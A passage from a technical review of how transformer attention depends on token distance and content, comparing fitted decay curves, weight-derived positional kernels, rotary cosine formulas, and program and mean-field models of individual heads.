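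The second number matters for *Power Law Guided Dynamic Sifting for Efficient Attention* (2025), in which Koley, Singhania and Bhatele ran five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on sequences of 4,096 tokens. At each step they recorded three quantiles of every head's attention weights, including the median, and they fitted a straight line to each quantile against the step number on log-log axes. The median R² was between 0.6 and 0.8, and they tried no other curve. The quantiles may well follow a power law, since noise lowers R², but a perfect exponential would have scored about as well.

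Koley and colleagues also tested whether a curve fitted to early steps could predict later ones, because they wanted to skip tokens that would get little attention. When they fitted only the first 64 steps, the curve often matched the full sequence worse than a flat line at the mean. With 512 steps, the median R² was around 0.6 or higher.

Their power law describes how quantiles of the attention weights change as the text grows, not how attention falls off with distance. In a head that attends evenly to all i tokens so far, every weight is 1/i, so every quantile follows an exact power law with an exponent of 1, even though the head has no preference for nearby tokens. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) derives a similar result for a head that favours a token at one fixed distance. The weight on that token falls roughly as 1/(α + c(L − 1)) as the sequence length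 L grows, where α and c are constants, even though the scores at existing distances stay the same.

A fair comparison fits every family to the same data, over distances from a few tokens to several hundred, because the families differ most in their tails. It then compares their likelihoods, meaning how probable each fitted curve makes the data under a stated model of the noise. Because extra parameters nearly always improve the fit, researchers often use the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises each one:

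AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood, and the preferred curve is the one with the lowest AIC. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, −2 ln L equals n · ln(RSS/n) plus a constant, where n is the number of points and RSS is the sum of squared residuals. For the GPT-2 fits in the table, the power law's AIC is about 15 lower than that of the exponential with a plateau and about 33 lower than that of the plain exponential.

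AIC only ranks the candidate curves, and all of them may be wrong. Errors at neighbouring distances tend to be correlated because they come from the same texts, and treating them as independent exaggerates how much better the top-ranked curve is. Predicting attention at distances left out of the fit is a useful second check, because a curve that matches the shape only locally will usually predict poorly there.

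### A test on individual heads

Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, compared three families of curves separately in each of GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads. In an electrical insulator, the influence of one electron on another decays exponentially with distance, and Lu wanted to know whether attention does the same. Before collecting data, Lu recorded a prediction that the exponential would have the lowest AIC in 65 to 85 percent of heads.

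It won in 2 heads, or 0.5 percent. At first the power law seemed to win, with 71 percent of heads. Then Lu found that the texts were so short that padding tokens filled an average of 84 percent of each input's 512 positions. Without the padding, the stretched exponential won in 64.6 percent of heads and the power law in 34.9 percent.

In layer 12, the middle layer, the correction lowered the power law's R² from 0.74 to 0.16. It raised the stretched exponential's from 0.80 to 0.93 and the exponential's from 0.36 to 0.63. The corrected values come from only four documents and distances up to 113 tokens, so the exact figures could easily change with more data.

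The evidence against the ordinary exponential is stronger than the evidence for the stretched exponential. A stretched exponential with β = 1 is an ordinary exponential, and varying β lets it fit shapes that an ordinary exponential can't. Lu points out that a mixture of two ordinary exponentials could produce the same shape. The comparison also left out curves with a plateau.

In a follow-up on Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, the exponential was never the best fit for more than 8 percent of heads. In another follow-up, which compared Pythia with GPT-2 and OPT, a trend with model size in one family reversed in another, so results from one family may not hold in another.

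### A power law built into the model

Zhang (2026), in *Attention's Gravitational Field*, argues that a power law is the natural form for attention and that an exponential only approximates it. The argument rests mainly on analogies with gravity, learning curves and the reliability of machines. Zhang also trained a small English-to-German translation model that multiplies each attention score by the curve (1 + d/r)^(−k). This shows whether a model can work well with such a decay, but not which curve ordinary models learn.

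The model was about as accurate as a standard one, at 70.45 percent against 70.59 percent. When Zhang also applied the factor to the values, power-law and exponential versions both reached 70.76 percent. Zhang suggests that the two curves are hard to distinguish at short distances. For instance, a power law with r = 24 and k = 2 has the same initial slope as an exponential with a decay length of 12. At distance 5, the two have fallen to 0.68 and 0.66 of their starting values. At distance 96, they have fallen to 0.04 and 0.0003, but both are so small that the difference may hardly affect a translation.

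Zhang's power law also applies to the scores. As a token gets farther away, its score shrinks towards zero, so its weight levels off.

### How far the results conflict

| Source | Quantity | Range | Curve | Rivals tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistry and colleagues | Scores of selected heads, by lag | Positive lags, after removing a trend fitted beyond ±50 | Exponential | None |
| Dangal and Shakya | Weights averaged over all heads, by distance | 5 to 95 tokens | Exponential, then a plateau (no formula) | None |
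| Lu | Weights of each head, by distance | Up to 113 tokens in the corrected middle-layer fits | Stretched exponential in most heads | Exponential, power law |
| Koley and colleagues | Quantiles of each head's weights, by generation step | 4,096 steps | Power law | None |
| Zhang | A factor built into the scores, by distance | Up to 128 tokens | Shifted power law | Exponential, which did equally well |

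Most of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different things. The same head can have scores that fall exponentially around a match, as Mistry and colleagues report, weights that follow a power law in ordinary text, and a median weight that shrinks as the text gets longer. Dangal and Shakya do measure the same kind of quantity as Kenealy and Mozer, but their GPT-2 numbers fit a power law better than the curve they name, at least up to 50 tokens.

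Averages over all heads look like power laws, but Lu's individual heads mostly look like stretched exponentials. Both findings could be right, because heads with slow decays dominate the average at long distances, and averaging many exponentials with different decay lengths can produce something close to a power law. Fitting the individual heads and their average in the same model on the same long texts would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

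A head may not have a single decay length. In *MemDecay*, Matam and Kim (2026) fitted an exponential to the decline in attention to each part of an agent's prompt as two small Qwen models generated text. Attention to the system instructions took 148 to 189 steps to halve, while attention to the model's own scratchpad reasoning took 14 to 16.

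## Can the curve be calculated from the weights instead of fitted?

The curves in the last section were all fitted to measured attention. But a head computes its scores from learned matrices, so we should also be able to calculate the curve from those matrices. Researchers have done this for the first layer of GPT-2 and have come close for models that encode position by rotating their queries and keys. Neither calculation adjusts any parameter to improve the match, so a flexible formula can't explain a good match.

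### Position and content in GPT-2's first layer

Alex Gibson worked out the GPT-2 case in *positional kernels of attention heads* and related essays. When the first layer reads the residual stream, each token's vector is the sum of just two learned vectors: e(x_j) for the token x_j, and P(j) for its position j. Leaving aside a rescaling step for now, the key is also a sum:

k(j) = K e(x_j) + K P(j)

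Here K is the head's key matrix. For a reading token at position i, the score splits in the same way:

s(i, j) = q(i) · K P(j) / √n + q(i) · K e(x_j) / √n

Exponentiating gives exp s(i, j) = p_j · f(x_j), where the positional factor p_j comes from the first term and the content factor f(x_j) from the second. Dividing each p_j by the sum of all of them gives the positional kernel, pos_j, which adds up to 1. The attention weight is then

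w(i, j) = pos_j f(x_j) / Σ_m pos_m f(x_m)

where m runs over every position up to i. If all the tokens were the same, f would cancel and the weights would equal the kernel. Suppose the kernel gives three tokens 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their content factors are 1, 4 and 1. The products are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.2, which sum to 1.9, so the weights are 0.26, 0.63 and 0.11.

Both factors depend on the query, and therefore on the attending token, but in practice the kernels keep much the same shape regardless of that token.

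The rescaling step is layer normalisation. Before the head reads a token's vector, GPT-2 divides it by a number roughly proportional to its length. That number depends on the token and the position together, so their contributions no longer separate cleanly. However, GPT-2's token and position vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the squared length of their sum is close to the sum of their squared lengths. The position vectors are also similar in length. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, found only moderate variation after the first 100 positions. The divisor therefore depends almost entirely on the token, which largely restores the separation.

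With this approximation, the calculated attention pattern typically differs from the true one by about 5 percent of the attention mass, meaning that moving 5 percent of the weight from some tokens to others would turn one pattern into the other. The error can be larger near the end of GPT-2's 1,024-token context, because the divisor varies by up to 15 percent between tokens and the effect depends on the size of the positional part of the score. Around position 500 that part is close to zero, so the variation has little effect. Around position 1,000 it is about 5, so a 15 percent change moves the score by 0.75 and roughly doubles a token's unnormalised weight.

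### Three kinds of kernel

The twelve heads of the first layer have kernels of three kinds.

| Kernel | Heads | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 3, 4, 7 | About the last 5 tokens |
| Slow decay | 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | About the last 50 tokens in six of the heads |
| Nearly uniform | 5, 11 | The whole text |

Gibson measures the kernel's width by its effective token count, 1/Σ pos_j². A kernel spread evenly over m tokens has a count of m, and an exponential with decay length τ has a count of about 2τ.

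Heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 have nearly the same kernel, a roughly exponential decay over about 50 tokens. Head 1's kernel also decays slowly, but head 1 is a duplicate-token head. Earlier work had classed heads 1, 5 and 10 together as duplicate-token heads, but the kernels show that heads 1 and 10 favour nearby copies, while head 5 attends to copies almost anywhere in the text.

The local and slowly decaying kernels also move with the reading token, so they depend on distance. Nothing in GPT-2's design requires this, because the model learns a separate vector for each absolute position. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. They split the first layer's scores into six terms without approximating layer normalisation. Two involve only positions. One rises almost linearly with the position of the attended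 token, and the other is wavy but also tends to be highest near the reading token.

The linear term accounts for both the exponential shape and the dependence on distance. A score that rises linearly with the attended token's position falls linearly with distance, at the same rate for every reading token. The softmax turns this linear fall into exponential decay.

Kamoda and colleagues' calculated curves agreed well with attention on web text for head 7 but not for head 1. A kernel describes attention to identical tokens, whereas an average attention curve also includes the content factor, which in a duplicate-token head is very large for copies of the current token. The calculation can therefore be right about the kernel and still predict average attention poorly.

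The mixture of narrow and wide kernels may also help to explain why GPT-2's overall average looks like a power law.

### What a wide kernel makes predictable

The denominator of the attention formula, Σ pos_m f(x_m), involves every earlier token, which makes a head's output hard to predict from the weights. For heads with wide kernels, though, the denominator is nearly constant. If the tokens were independent draws from some distribution, its variance would be at most

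(Σ pos_m²) · Var(f)

which is the variance of the content factor divided by the effective token count. Suppose the content factor has a standard deviation of half its mean. With an effective token count of 100, the denominator then varies by about 5 percent, and with a count of 5 it varies by about 22 percent.

Words in real text aren't independent, since a passage keeps to one subject and style. Head 6 attends more to keywords and head 8 to common function words, so their denominators change with the density of keywords. Gibson estimates that treating the denominator as a constant causes errors of up to 25 percent for these two heads in ordinary prose, and much smaller errors for the other four. The constant has to be measured by running the model on a sample text, because the weights alone don't determine which words occur.

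Once the denominators are constants, each token's contribution to a head's output no longer depends on the other tokens. Because the six heads share a kernel, their outputs also combine into a single running sum over the last 50 or so tokens, in which recent tokens count for more and word order hardly matters.

Gibson used this tally to predict what neurons in the first layer respond to. GPT-2 has 3,072 such neurons, which process each token's vector after the attention heads have added their results. For each neuron, the calculation gives the contribution of every token in the vocabulary, with the reading token fixed as "the". For about 100 neurons, at least one token contributed more than 5. For the vast majority of these, the tokens that contributed most pointed to a recognisable topic, language or sentiment, such as cooking, astronomy or Spanish.

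For neuron 704, the calculation gave a better description than looking at the strongest examples. The neuron's most positive tokens include "UK", "favour", "behaviour" and "£", and its most negative include "mom", "favor", "color" and "Texas", so it appears to distinguish Commonwealth from American English. The texts that activate it most are price lists full of pound signs, which led some automated methods to label it a currency neuron.

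The numerical predictions are less accurate. For a neuron that responds to religious text, the predicted activation had roughly the same shape as the real one and mostly showed when the neuron would fire, but it was about 0.5 too high or too low at individual tokens. This is probably mainly because the calculation uses a fixed reading token, while real queries vary from word to word. There is therefore good evidence that the calculation can identify which contexts a neuron detects, but only weak evidence that it can predict the neuron's exact activation.

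### Later layers

After the first layer, the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier heads and neurons, and some of these carry information about position. The split into a token vector and a position vector therefore no longer follows from the model's design.

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, approximately separated position from context by averaging. They ran thousands of texts through a model and wrote each vector in a layer as a sum of four parts: an overall mean, the average effect of its position, the average effect of its text, and a residual. In GPT-2 the position and text parts were almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.05. Each of a head's scores is then a sum of four terms, because the query and the key can each contribute either position or everything else.

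In more than 43 percent of GPT-2's heads, the term that pairs position with position was highest at the reading token itself for most positions. Because the position parts change smoothly along the text, nearby tokens also get high scores, which gives a local attention pattern. In induction heads, by contrast, the term without position determined where the head attended, as expected of heads that respond to a match. Song and Zhong note that the residual part isn't negligible and contains information about individual tokens.

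Gibson's kernels for later layers rely on the same kind of averaging. Gibson calculates them from the average key at each position over about 500 texts, assuming that the average content is the same at every position. This assumption fails at the start of a text, where many heads use the first token as an attention sink, so the calculation leaves out the first few tokens. Gibson treats these kernels only as heuristics. In one check, three known induction heads in layer 5 had nearly uniform kernels, as expected.

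### Rotary embeddings and a sum of cosines

Most current models use rotary position embeddings, which act inside each head, instead of adding position vectors to the residual stream. The head divides its query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. A query or key with 128 entries has 64 pairs, and each rotates at its own speed. In the usual design, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a full circle.

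*TriAttention* (2026) derives a distance curve from this design. In pair f, let the query arrow have length |q_f| and angle α_f before rotation, and let the key arrow have length |k_f| and angle β_f. If the pair turns by ω_f per token, the two angles become α_f + ω_f·i and β_f + ω_f·j. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. With Δ = i − j for the distance, the score, apart from the constant factor 1/√n, is

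s(i, j) = Σ_f |q_f| |k_f| cos(ω_f Δ + φ_f), where φ_f = α_f − β_f

This is exact for any two tokens, but the lengths and angles depend on what the tokens are. If a head's queries all lie close to one fixed centre, and its keys close to another, the mean query and mean key can stand in for them. The amplitudes and phases are then constants, and the score depends only on distance:

ŝ(Δ) = Σ_f A_f cos(ω_f Δ + φ_f)

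Take a head with just two pairs, which turn by 0.5 and 0.1 radians per token. In the fast pair, the mean query has length 2 and angle 0, and the mean key has length 1 and angle 1. This gives an amplitude of 2 × 1 = 2 and a phase of 0 − 1 = −1. In the slow pair, the mean query has length 3 and angle 0.3, and the mean key has length 1 and angle 0.5, so the amplitude is 3 and the phase is −0.2. The curve is

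ŝ(Δ) = 2 cos(0.5Δ − 1) + 3 cos(0.1Δ − 0.2)

| Distance | Fast pair | Slow pair | Score | Weight relative to distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.08 | 2.94 | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 2.87 | 3.01 | 0.14 |
| 8 | −1.98 | 2.48 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 14 | 1.92 | 1.09 | 3.01 | 0.14 |
| 20 | −1.82 | −0.68 | −2.50 | 0.0006 |

Both cosines peak at distance 2, so the head attends most to the token two places back. The fast pair makes this peak narrow, but it also repeats, producing a second peak near distance 14. The slow pair keeps the second peak lower than the first. A real head has many more pairs, and different centres would put the main peak elsewhere, even far back in the text. The exponential and power-law families cannot produce such a second peak.

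### Do queries and keys really cluster?

*TriAttention* measures clustering by dividing the length of the mean vector by the mean length of the vectors. The result, R, is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and 0 if they point evenly in all directions. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the average R was between 0.977 and 0.980 on mathematics, code and chat. Between 85 and 90 percent of heads had an R above 0.95, depending on the measurement. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found similar stability in Gemma 7B, whose queries use the rotation speeds in nearly the same proportions on different kinds of text.

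Vectors with an R of 0.98 are tightly clustered but still vary enough for content to affect the attention scores. If the vectors are equally long, they typically deviate from their mean by √(1 − R²) of that length, or about 20 percent. In a head with long queries and keys, deviations of that size can change a score more than distance does.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, arrived at the same sum of cosines by studying heads that attend at a fixed distance. They picked heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that put at least 10 percent of their attention, on average, at one distance between 0 and 4 tokens. In these heads, a single direction accounted for over 90 percent of the squared size of the queries, the keys or both. Fast and medium-speed pairs contributed most to the pattern. The pattern also persisted on prompts of random tokens,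 which is strong evidence that it comes from the model rather than from regularities in the text.

Cheng and colleagues also looked for the cause of the clustering in the models' first layers. In Gemma and Llama, the token vectors lie roughly on a cone around a common axis, and the heads' matrices pick out that axis. In Qwen2.5, the queries and keys are dominated by large constant vectors added to them. The constant added to the keys helps shape the curve because it rotates with each key's position. GPT-2 doesn't rotate its keys, so a constant added to all of them has no effect.

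*TriAttention* finds clustering in most heads, whereas Cheng and colleagues find much weaker clustering outside the heads they selected. This could be because they studied different models, or because *TriAttention* computes R separately for each pair of entries while Cheng and colleagues analyse whole vectors.

### How well the cosine curve predicts scores

To test the curve, *TriAttention* used the mean queries and keys from calibration text to predict the scores of all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on a sequence of about 10,000 tokens. For each query, it calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual scores at distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and averaged over queries. The first head of the first layer, chosen in advance as the example, had a correlation of 0.72. The mean over all heads was above 0.5 in each of three models, from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

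The example head has a higher correlation than most. Only 13 percent of Qwen3-8B's heads had a correlation above 0.7, and 53.5 percent had one above 0.5.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so 0.72 corresponds to about 52 percent and 0.5 to 25 percent. The unexplained variance can still have a large effect on the attention weights after the softmax. If one query's scores have a standard deviation of 2, a correlation of 0.72 leaves a typical error of about 1.4, which changes a token's unnormalised weight by a factor of four. Correlation also ignores scale, so a predicted curve with the right shape but peaks half as high as the real ones would have the same correlation as one with the correct heights.

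These figures aren't comparable with the R² values of the earlier fits, many of which were above 0.9. Those fits described averages, in which most of the effect of content had already cancelled out. *TriAttention* compares its curve with the scores of individual queries, where the score at each distance depends on the content of a single token. A correlation of 0.72 is impressive for a curve that ignores what the tokens are. It would be more convincing if *TriAttention* reported a baseline, because any smoothly declining curve will correlate to some extent with the scores of a head that favours nearby tokens.

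*TriAttention* also offers some practical evidence, because it uses the cosines to decide which keys a model can discard to save memory. Without the cosine part, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 42.1 to 18.8 percent. The source of the calibration text made little difference, and even the code of Google's home page worked about as well as chat data. But the method combines the mean query with each actual key, so its success is stronger evidence for the clustering of queries than for the full distance curve.

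### Calculated against fitted

With 64 pairs, the cosine formula has 64 amplitudes and 64 phases, but *TriAttention*'s test uses only 14 distances up to 10,000 tokens. Fitting those 128 parameters to 14 points could match any head perfectly, so even a perfect match would reveal nothing about the head. When the parameters are calculated from the mean queries and keys instead, the formula can fail, so its partial success is informative. The calculation also identifies what produces the curve and predicts how the curve would change if those means changed.

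Neither calculation uses the weights alone, however.

| Calculation | Measured on text | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, GPT-2's first layer | Nothing for the kernel; the denominators for the heads' output | One reading token stands for all; layer normalisation barely depends on position |
| Kernel, later layers | The average key at each position | Average content is the same at every position |
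| Sum of cosines | The mean query and mean key | Tight clustering |

A weaker version of the last assumption is enough to predict only the average score at each distance. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* proves that this average equals the sum of cosines exactly, with or without clustering, if the reading token and the attended token are independent. The proof writes the query and the key each as a mean plus a deviation. Their product has four terms, and the three that contain a deviation average to zero.

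The same work includes a case where independence fails. In small models trained to copy the token two or three places back, the calculated curve peaked at the right distance. In models trained to copy the previous token, it peaked at distance 0, although the heads attended to distance 1. At distance 0 the head compares a token with itself, so the query and key are not independent. The deviations then lower the score by an amount the curve leaves out.

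## How can a fit describe heads that respond to what the tokens say?

The curves so far predict attention from a token's position, measured by its distance or its lag from a match. Many heads instead select tokens by grammatical role, meaning or identity. Researchers describe these heads with models that take the text itself as input: short programs, tables of average attention between token types, lists of rules, and regressions on a few named properties.

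### Where a distance curve fails

A curve over distance peaks at the same distance for every word, so it can't predict which token a head attends to most any better than the best fixed rule, such as "two words back". In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested such rules against attention heads in BERT, an older Google model that can attend forwards as well as backwards. Using newspaper text with annotated grammar, they compared the best fixed rule for each grammatical relation with the head that most often attended to the correct word.

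| Word and its target | Example | Best head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object to verb | promise → broke | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Determiner to noun | the → house | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Passive auxiliary to verb | was → broken | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Noun modifier to noun | stone → wall | 70.4% | 70.2% |

Choosing the best of 144 heads for each relation slightly inflates their scores, but luck cannot explain gaps of 40 points. For noun modifiers, however, the best head does no better than always choosing the next word, so a distance curve would lose almost no accuracy. Distance helps less with finding an earlier mention of the same person or thing. One head did this correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for choosing the nearest mention.

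It is also possible to mistake position for grammar. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, calculated how much of each GPT-2 head's attention links grammatically related words. The highest share, 42 percent, belonged to head 11 of layer 4, which simply attends to the previous token. Neighbouring words in their texts happened to be related 42 percent of the time. They identified such heads by measuring how much attention changes from one text to another:

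variability = Σ |w(i, j) − w̄(i, j)| / (2 Σ w(i, j))

Here w̄(i, j) is the average weight from position i to position j, and the sums run over all texts and positions. Variability is 0 for a head that attends to the same positions whatever the text. Head 11's variability was 0.004, so a positional description is enough for it, at least over the ten tokens used per sentence.

In many heads, attention depends on both content and distance. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) trains transformers on artificial languages with known grammars and reports that attention depended strongly on distance, in different ways for different heads. After subtracting each head's average weight at each distance, it found that the remaining attention favoured tokens that end a grammatical unit and dropped rapidly for their neighbours. A distance curve could match the averages perfectly and still miss this pattern.

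Lag curves have a similar weakness. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads that attend to the last token of a multi-token word or name and seem to copy the whole concept at once. Their lag must vary with the length of the word. Ablating these heads impaired tasks that involve copying meaning, whereas ordinary induction heads mattered for word-for-word copying.

Researchers have to alter the text to separate the effects of meaning and position. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used phrases such as "marinated lamb", in which the first word (the cue) determines the meaning of the second. One head in Pythia-14M gave the cue 76 percent of its attention on average, but a head that simply attends to the previous token would do the same. They subtracted each head's usual attention to the previous token, inserted "kind of" between the two words, and tried cues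 that were verbs instead of adjectives. The heads in Pythia-14M were highly sensitive to the cue's position and part of speech. Several heads in the larger Pythia-410M still attended to the cue.

### Programs that predict the attention matrix

Hayes and colleagues have a language model write a Python function for each head. The function takes a sentence and returns a predicted attention weight for every pair of tokens.

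They record the head's attention on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. They list the largest 2.5 percent of the attention weights, with the tokens involved, in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, then writes a function to predict the head's attention, which may use standard software for arithmetic and grammatical analysis. After scoring the function, they show the language model the function's best and worst predictions and ask for one revision. They keep whichever version does better on held-out stories.

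The whole process produced fewer than 4,000 candidate programs and cost about $150. The final set has 1,664 programs, one for each head of BERT-base, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B.

The examples in the prompt limit what a program can capture. In one sample prompt, for head 1 of GPT-2's first layer, nearly every token attends almost entirely to itself. Gibson's analysis identifies this as a duplicate-token head, but no word repeats in the sample sentence, so each token can match only itself. A program that always returns "attend to the current token" would fit that sentence almost perfectly but fail on sentences with repeated words.

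The score is the overlap measure defined earlier, intersection over union. Suppose a head has these weights on the sentence "So Tom met Tom":

| Reading token | So | Tom | met | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 1 | | | |
| Tom | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| met | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| Tom | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A program that puts all attention on the first token matches 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 of the head's attention in the four rows. Adding up the smaller of the two values at each position gives 3.1, and adding up the larger gives 4.9, so the overlap is 3.1/4.9, or 0.63. A better program attends to an earlier copy of the current token, or to the first token if there is none. Its sums are 3.4 and 4.6, for an overlap of 0.74. The first program misses the head's attention to earlier copies, which is its only interesting behavior, but scores only 0.11 lower.

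Because every row sums to 1 in both matrices, the overlap depends only on m, the average share of attention that the program places correctly:

overlap = m / (2 − m)

An overlap of 0.69 therefore means that about 82 percent of the attention is in the right place, and 0.79 means about 88 percent.

Those are the average overlaps that Hayes and colleagues report for GPT-2 and Llama-3B, with TinyLlama in between at 0.74. For each head, they use the best program from a shared library, even if it was made for a different head. BERT had the lowest scores, which they attribute to its two-way attention. The averages are somewhat uncertain, because in an appendix they report 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama. They also describe Llama-3B's matches there as moderate compared with GPT-2's, which is hard to reconcile with its higher average.

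The programs beat three baselines in every model: all attention on a random token for each query, all attention on one random token for the whole text, and attention spread evenly. The comparison leaves out the obvious baseline of always choosing the first token. Vig and Belinkov found that GPT-2 puts 57 percent of its attention on the first token on average, and that some heads put more than 97 percent there. At 57 and 97 percent, the first-token baseline would have overlaps of 0.40 and 0.94.

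Hayes and colleagues had a language model sort the programs into six categories, and programs that attend mainly to the first token fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads. These programs dominated the early layers, while syntactic programs had a larger share in the middle ones. The early-layer result is odd because Vig and Belinkov found that heads in GPT-2's first layers pay little attention to the first token. The labels may be unreliable there, since they are based on the short descriptions attached to the programs and the early layers have the poorest fits.

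In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead use a model's weights to derive programs in RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They write each head's score as a sum of terms that compare the reading token's identity or position with the attended token's. They then remove terms that make no difference and try to replace the learned matrices with simple tests, such as "key equals query". A program passes if its predictions match the model's at every relevant position on at least 90 percent of inputs.

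This method often produced short, readable programs for small transformers that had learned tasks such as copying or matching brackets and could handle longer inputs than they had trained on. It failed for models that could not handle longer inputs. Agreement with the whole model's output is stronger evidence than overlap with one head's attention, but it has not been shown for any language model of practical size.

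### Average attention from one token type to another

Adler and colleagues tabulate averages instead of choosing a formula. For a query of type s, they add up the attention it gives to all tokens of type t. The mean field P(s, t) is the average of this total over every s query in a large body of text, counting the total as zero when t is absent. A second table, W(s, t), averages only over contexts that contain t. Multiplying W(s, t) by the probability that t is present gives P(s, t).

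If "October" is present in one context out of 200, and a head's "was" queries give it an average attention of 0.4 when it is present, then W is 0.4 and P is 0.4/200 = 0.002.

To predict attention in a particular text, Adler and colleagues take the values of W for the types that occur in it and rescale them to sum to 1:

Â(s, t) = W(s, t) / Σ_u W(s, u)

This version of the formula is for texts in which no type repeats. If the text is just "October was", and "was" gives itself 0.3 on average, the prediction is 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 for "October" and 0.43 for "was". Word order doesn't affect the prediction.

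Estimating the tables requires no optimisation, only one run of the model over 1.5 to 2 million tokens of web text to accumulate averages for the 1,000 most common token types. These types make up 64 to 68 percent of the text. Each head's table still has about a million entries.

The mean field predicts a type's average vector in each layer well. The calculation starts from the model's input vectors and doesn't require running the model on any text. At each layer, it combines the average values according to P and applies the rest of the layer once to the result. Adler and colleagues subtracted the mean over all types, then found that the cosine similarity between the predicted vectors and the true averages was 0.91 on average in GPT-2, 0.83 in Gemma-2 and 0.82 in Qwen-3-14B.

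Some of this accuracy doesn't depend on attention to other words. Running each token through GPT-2 without any context gives 0.80, and replacing the mean field with a table of how often words occur near each other gives 0.83. The mean field's advantage over the context-free prediction is larger in Qwen-3-14B, where that prediction reaches only 0.52. Predictions for two Llama models were clearly worse, which Adler and colleagues attribute to the layers' other components rather than to attention.

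### Replacing every head early in training

Adler and colleagues also tested whether a model could work with mean fields alone. In 19 training checkpoints from each of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, they replaced the output of every head with a prediction made from Â and the average value vector of each type. They did this only for queries of the 1,000 most common types.

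Up to about step 100, the replacement barely changed the loss, even though training had reduced the loss by more than three nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error) by then. The replacement's effect grew from about step 128 and rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when induction heads form in Pythia. The timing was the same in all three models despite a 75-fold difference in size.

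The mean field fits heads well early in training mainly because they are hardly selective yet. A head's attention to different types varies by a factor of only about 1.5 at initialisation, but by a factor of more than 20 by the end of training. The learning in the first hundred steps therefore takes place in the model's other components.

### What departures from the average reveal

Later in training, the errors of the mean field become informative. Adler and colleagues define a head's deviation on a text as

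D = 1 − cos(z, ẑ)

where z is the head's actual output and ẑ is the output predicted from the averages. A head can deviate because it attends to unusual tokens, or because the tokens it attends to carry unusual values in this context. Unlike the other measures so far, D therefore also reflects what the head copies.

They expected deviation to rise with in-context learning, in which a model uses patterns or examples in its prompt to make predictions. The table gives their averages for GPT-2 on four kinds of prompt. The last two columns give the increases in loss, in nats, from replacing all heads with their mean fields and from shuffling the earlier tokens.

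| Prompt | Deviation | Loss increase, mean field | Loss increase, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens with a repeated passage | 0.46 | 9.19 | 7.09 |
| Five examples of a task | 0.37 | 9.90 | 5.86 |
| Ordinary web text | 0.29 | 2.36 | 2.53 |
| Random tokens, nothing repeated | 0.29 | −0.82 | 0.20 |

Deviation is highest where the model has to use the prompt, but ordinary text and unrepeated random tokens have the same deviation. Random tokens produce unusual attention because they form combinations that are rare in real text, so high deviation alone does not establish in-context learning.

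When Adler and colleagues presented a 128-token passage twice, the deviation jumped at the start of the second copy. It rose most in head 1 of layer 5, the head that prompted Li and colleagues to try a memory model. Adler and colleagues also compared each Pythia-160m head's deviation on ordinary text with its tendency to behave like an induction head. The two were unrelated up to training step 256, but their correlation peaked at 0.71 when induction heads formed.

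The top twenty of GPT-2's 144 heads, ranked by deviation on ordinary text, include three induction heads and five heads that earlier work had found to copy names. But five of the top seven mostly move information about position. Head 1 of layer 5 isn't in the top twenty.

Previous-token and duplicate-token heads both rank near the bottom, but for different reasons. On any single text, the mean field describes a previous-token head's attention poorly, because it spreads attention over many types while the head concentrates on one token. These errors cancel in the ranking, which averages each head's output over all contexts before making the comparison. Duplicate-token heads rank low because their attention goes predictably to tokens of the same type as the current token.

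The deviation can also carry a task from one prompt to another. Adler and colleagues averaged it over prompts with examples of a task, then added the average to a prompt with none. Using the ten heads with the highest deviation, Gemma-2-2B gave the right antonym 76 percent of the time but the right capital city only 1 percent of the time. Using heads chosen by a causal search instead, it gave the right capital 91 percent of the time. The deviation evidently contains information about the task, but its size does not reliably show which heads matter.

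### Rules for when a feature appears

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) look for short rules, which are easier to read than a table with a million entries. They use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Then they look for pairs of input features that turn on a given feature in a head's output.

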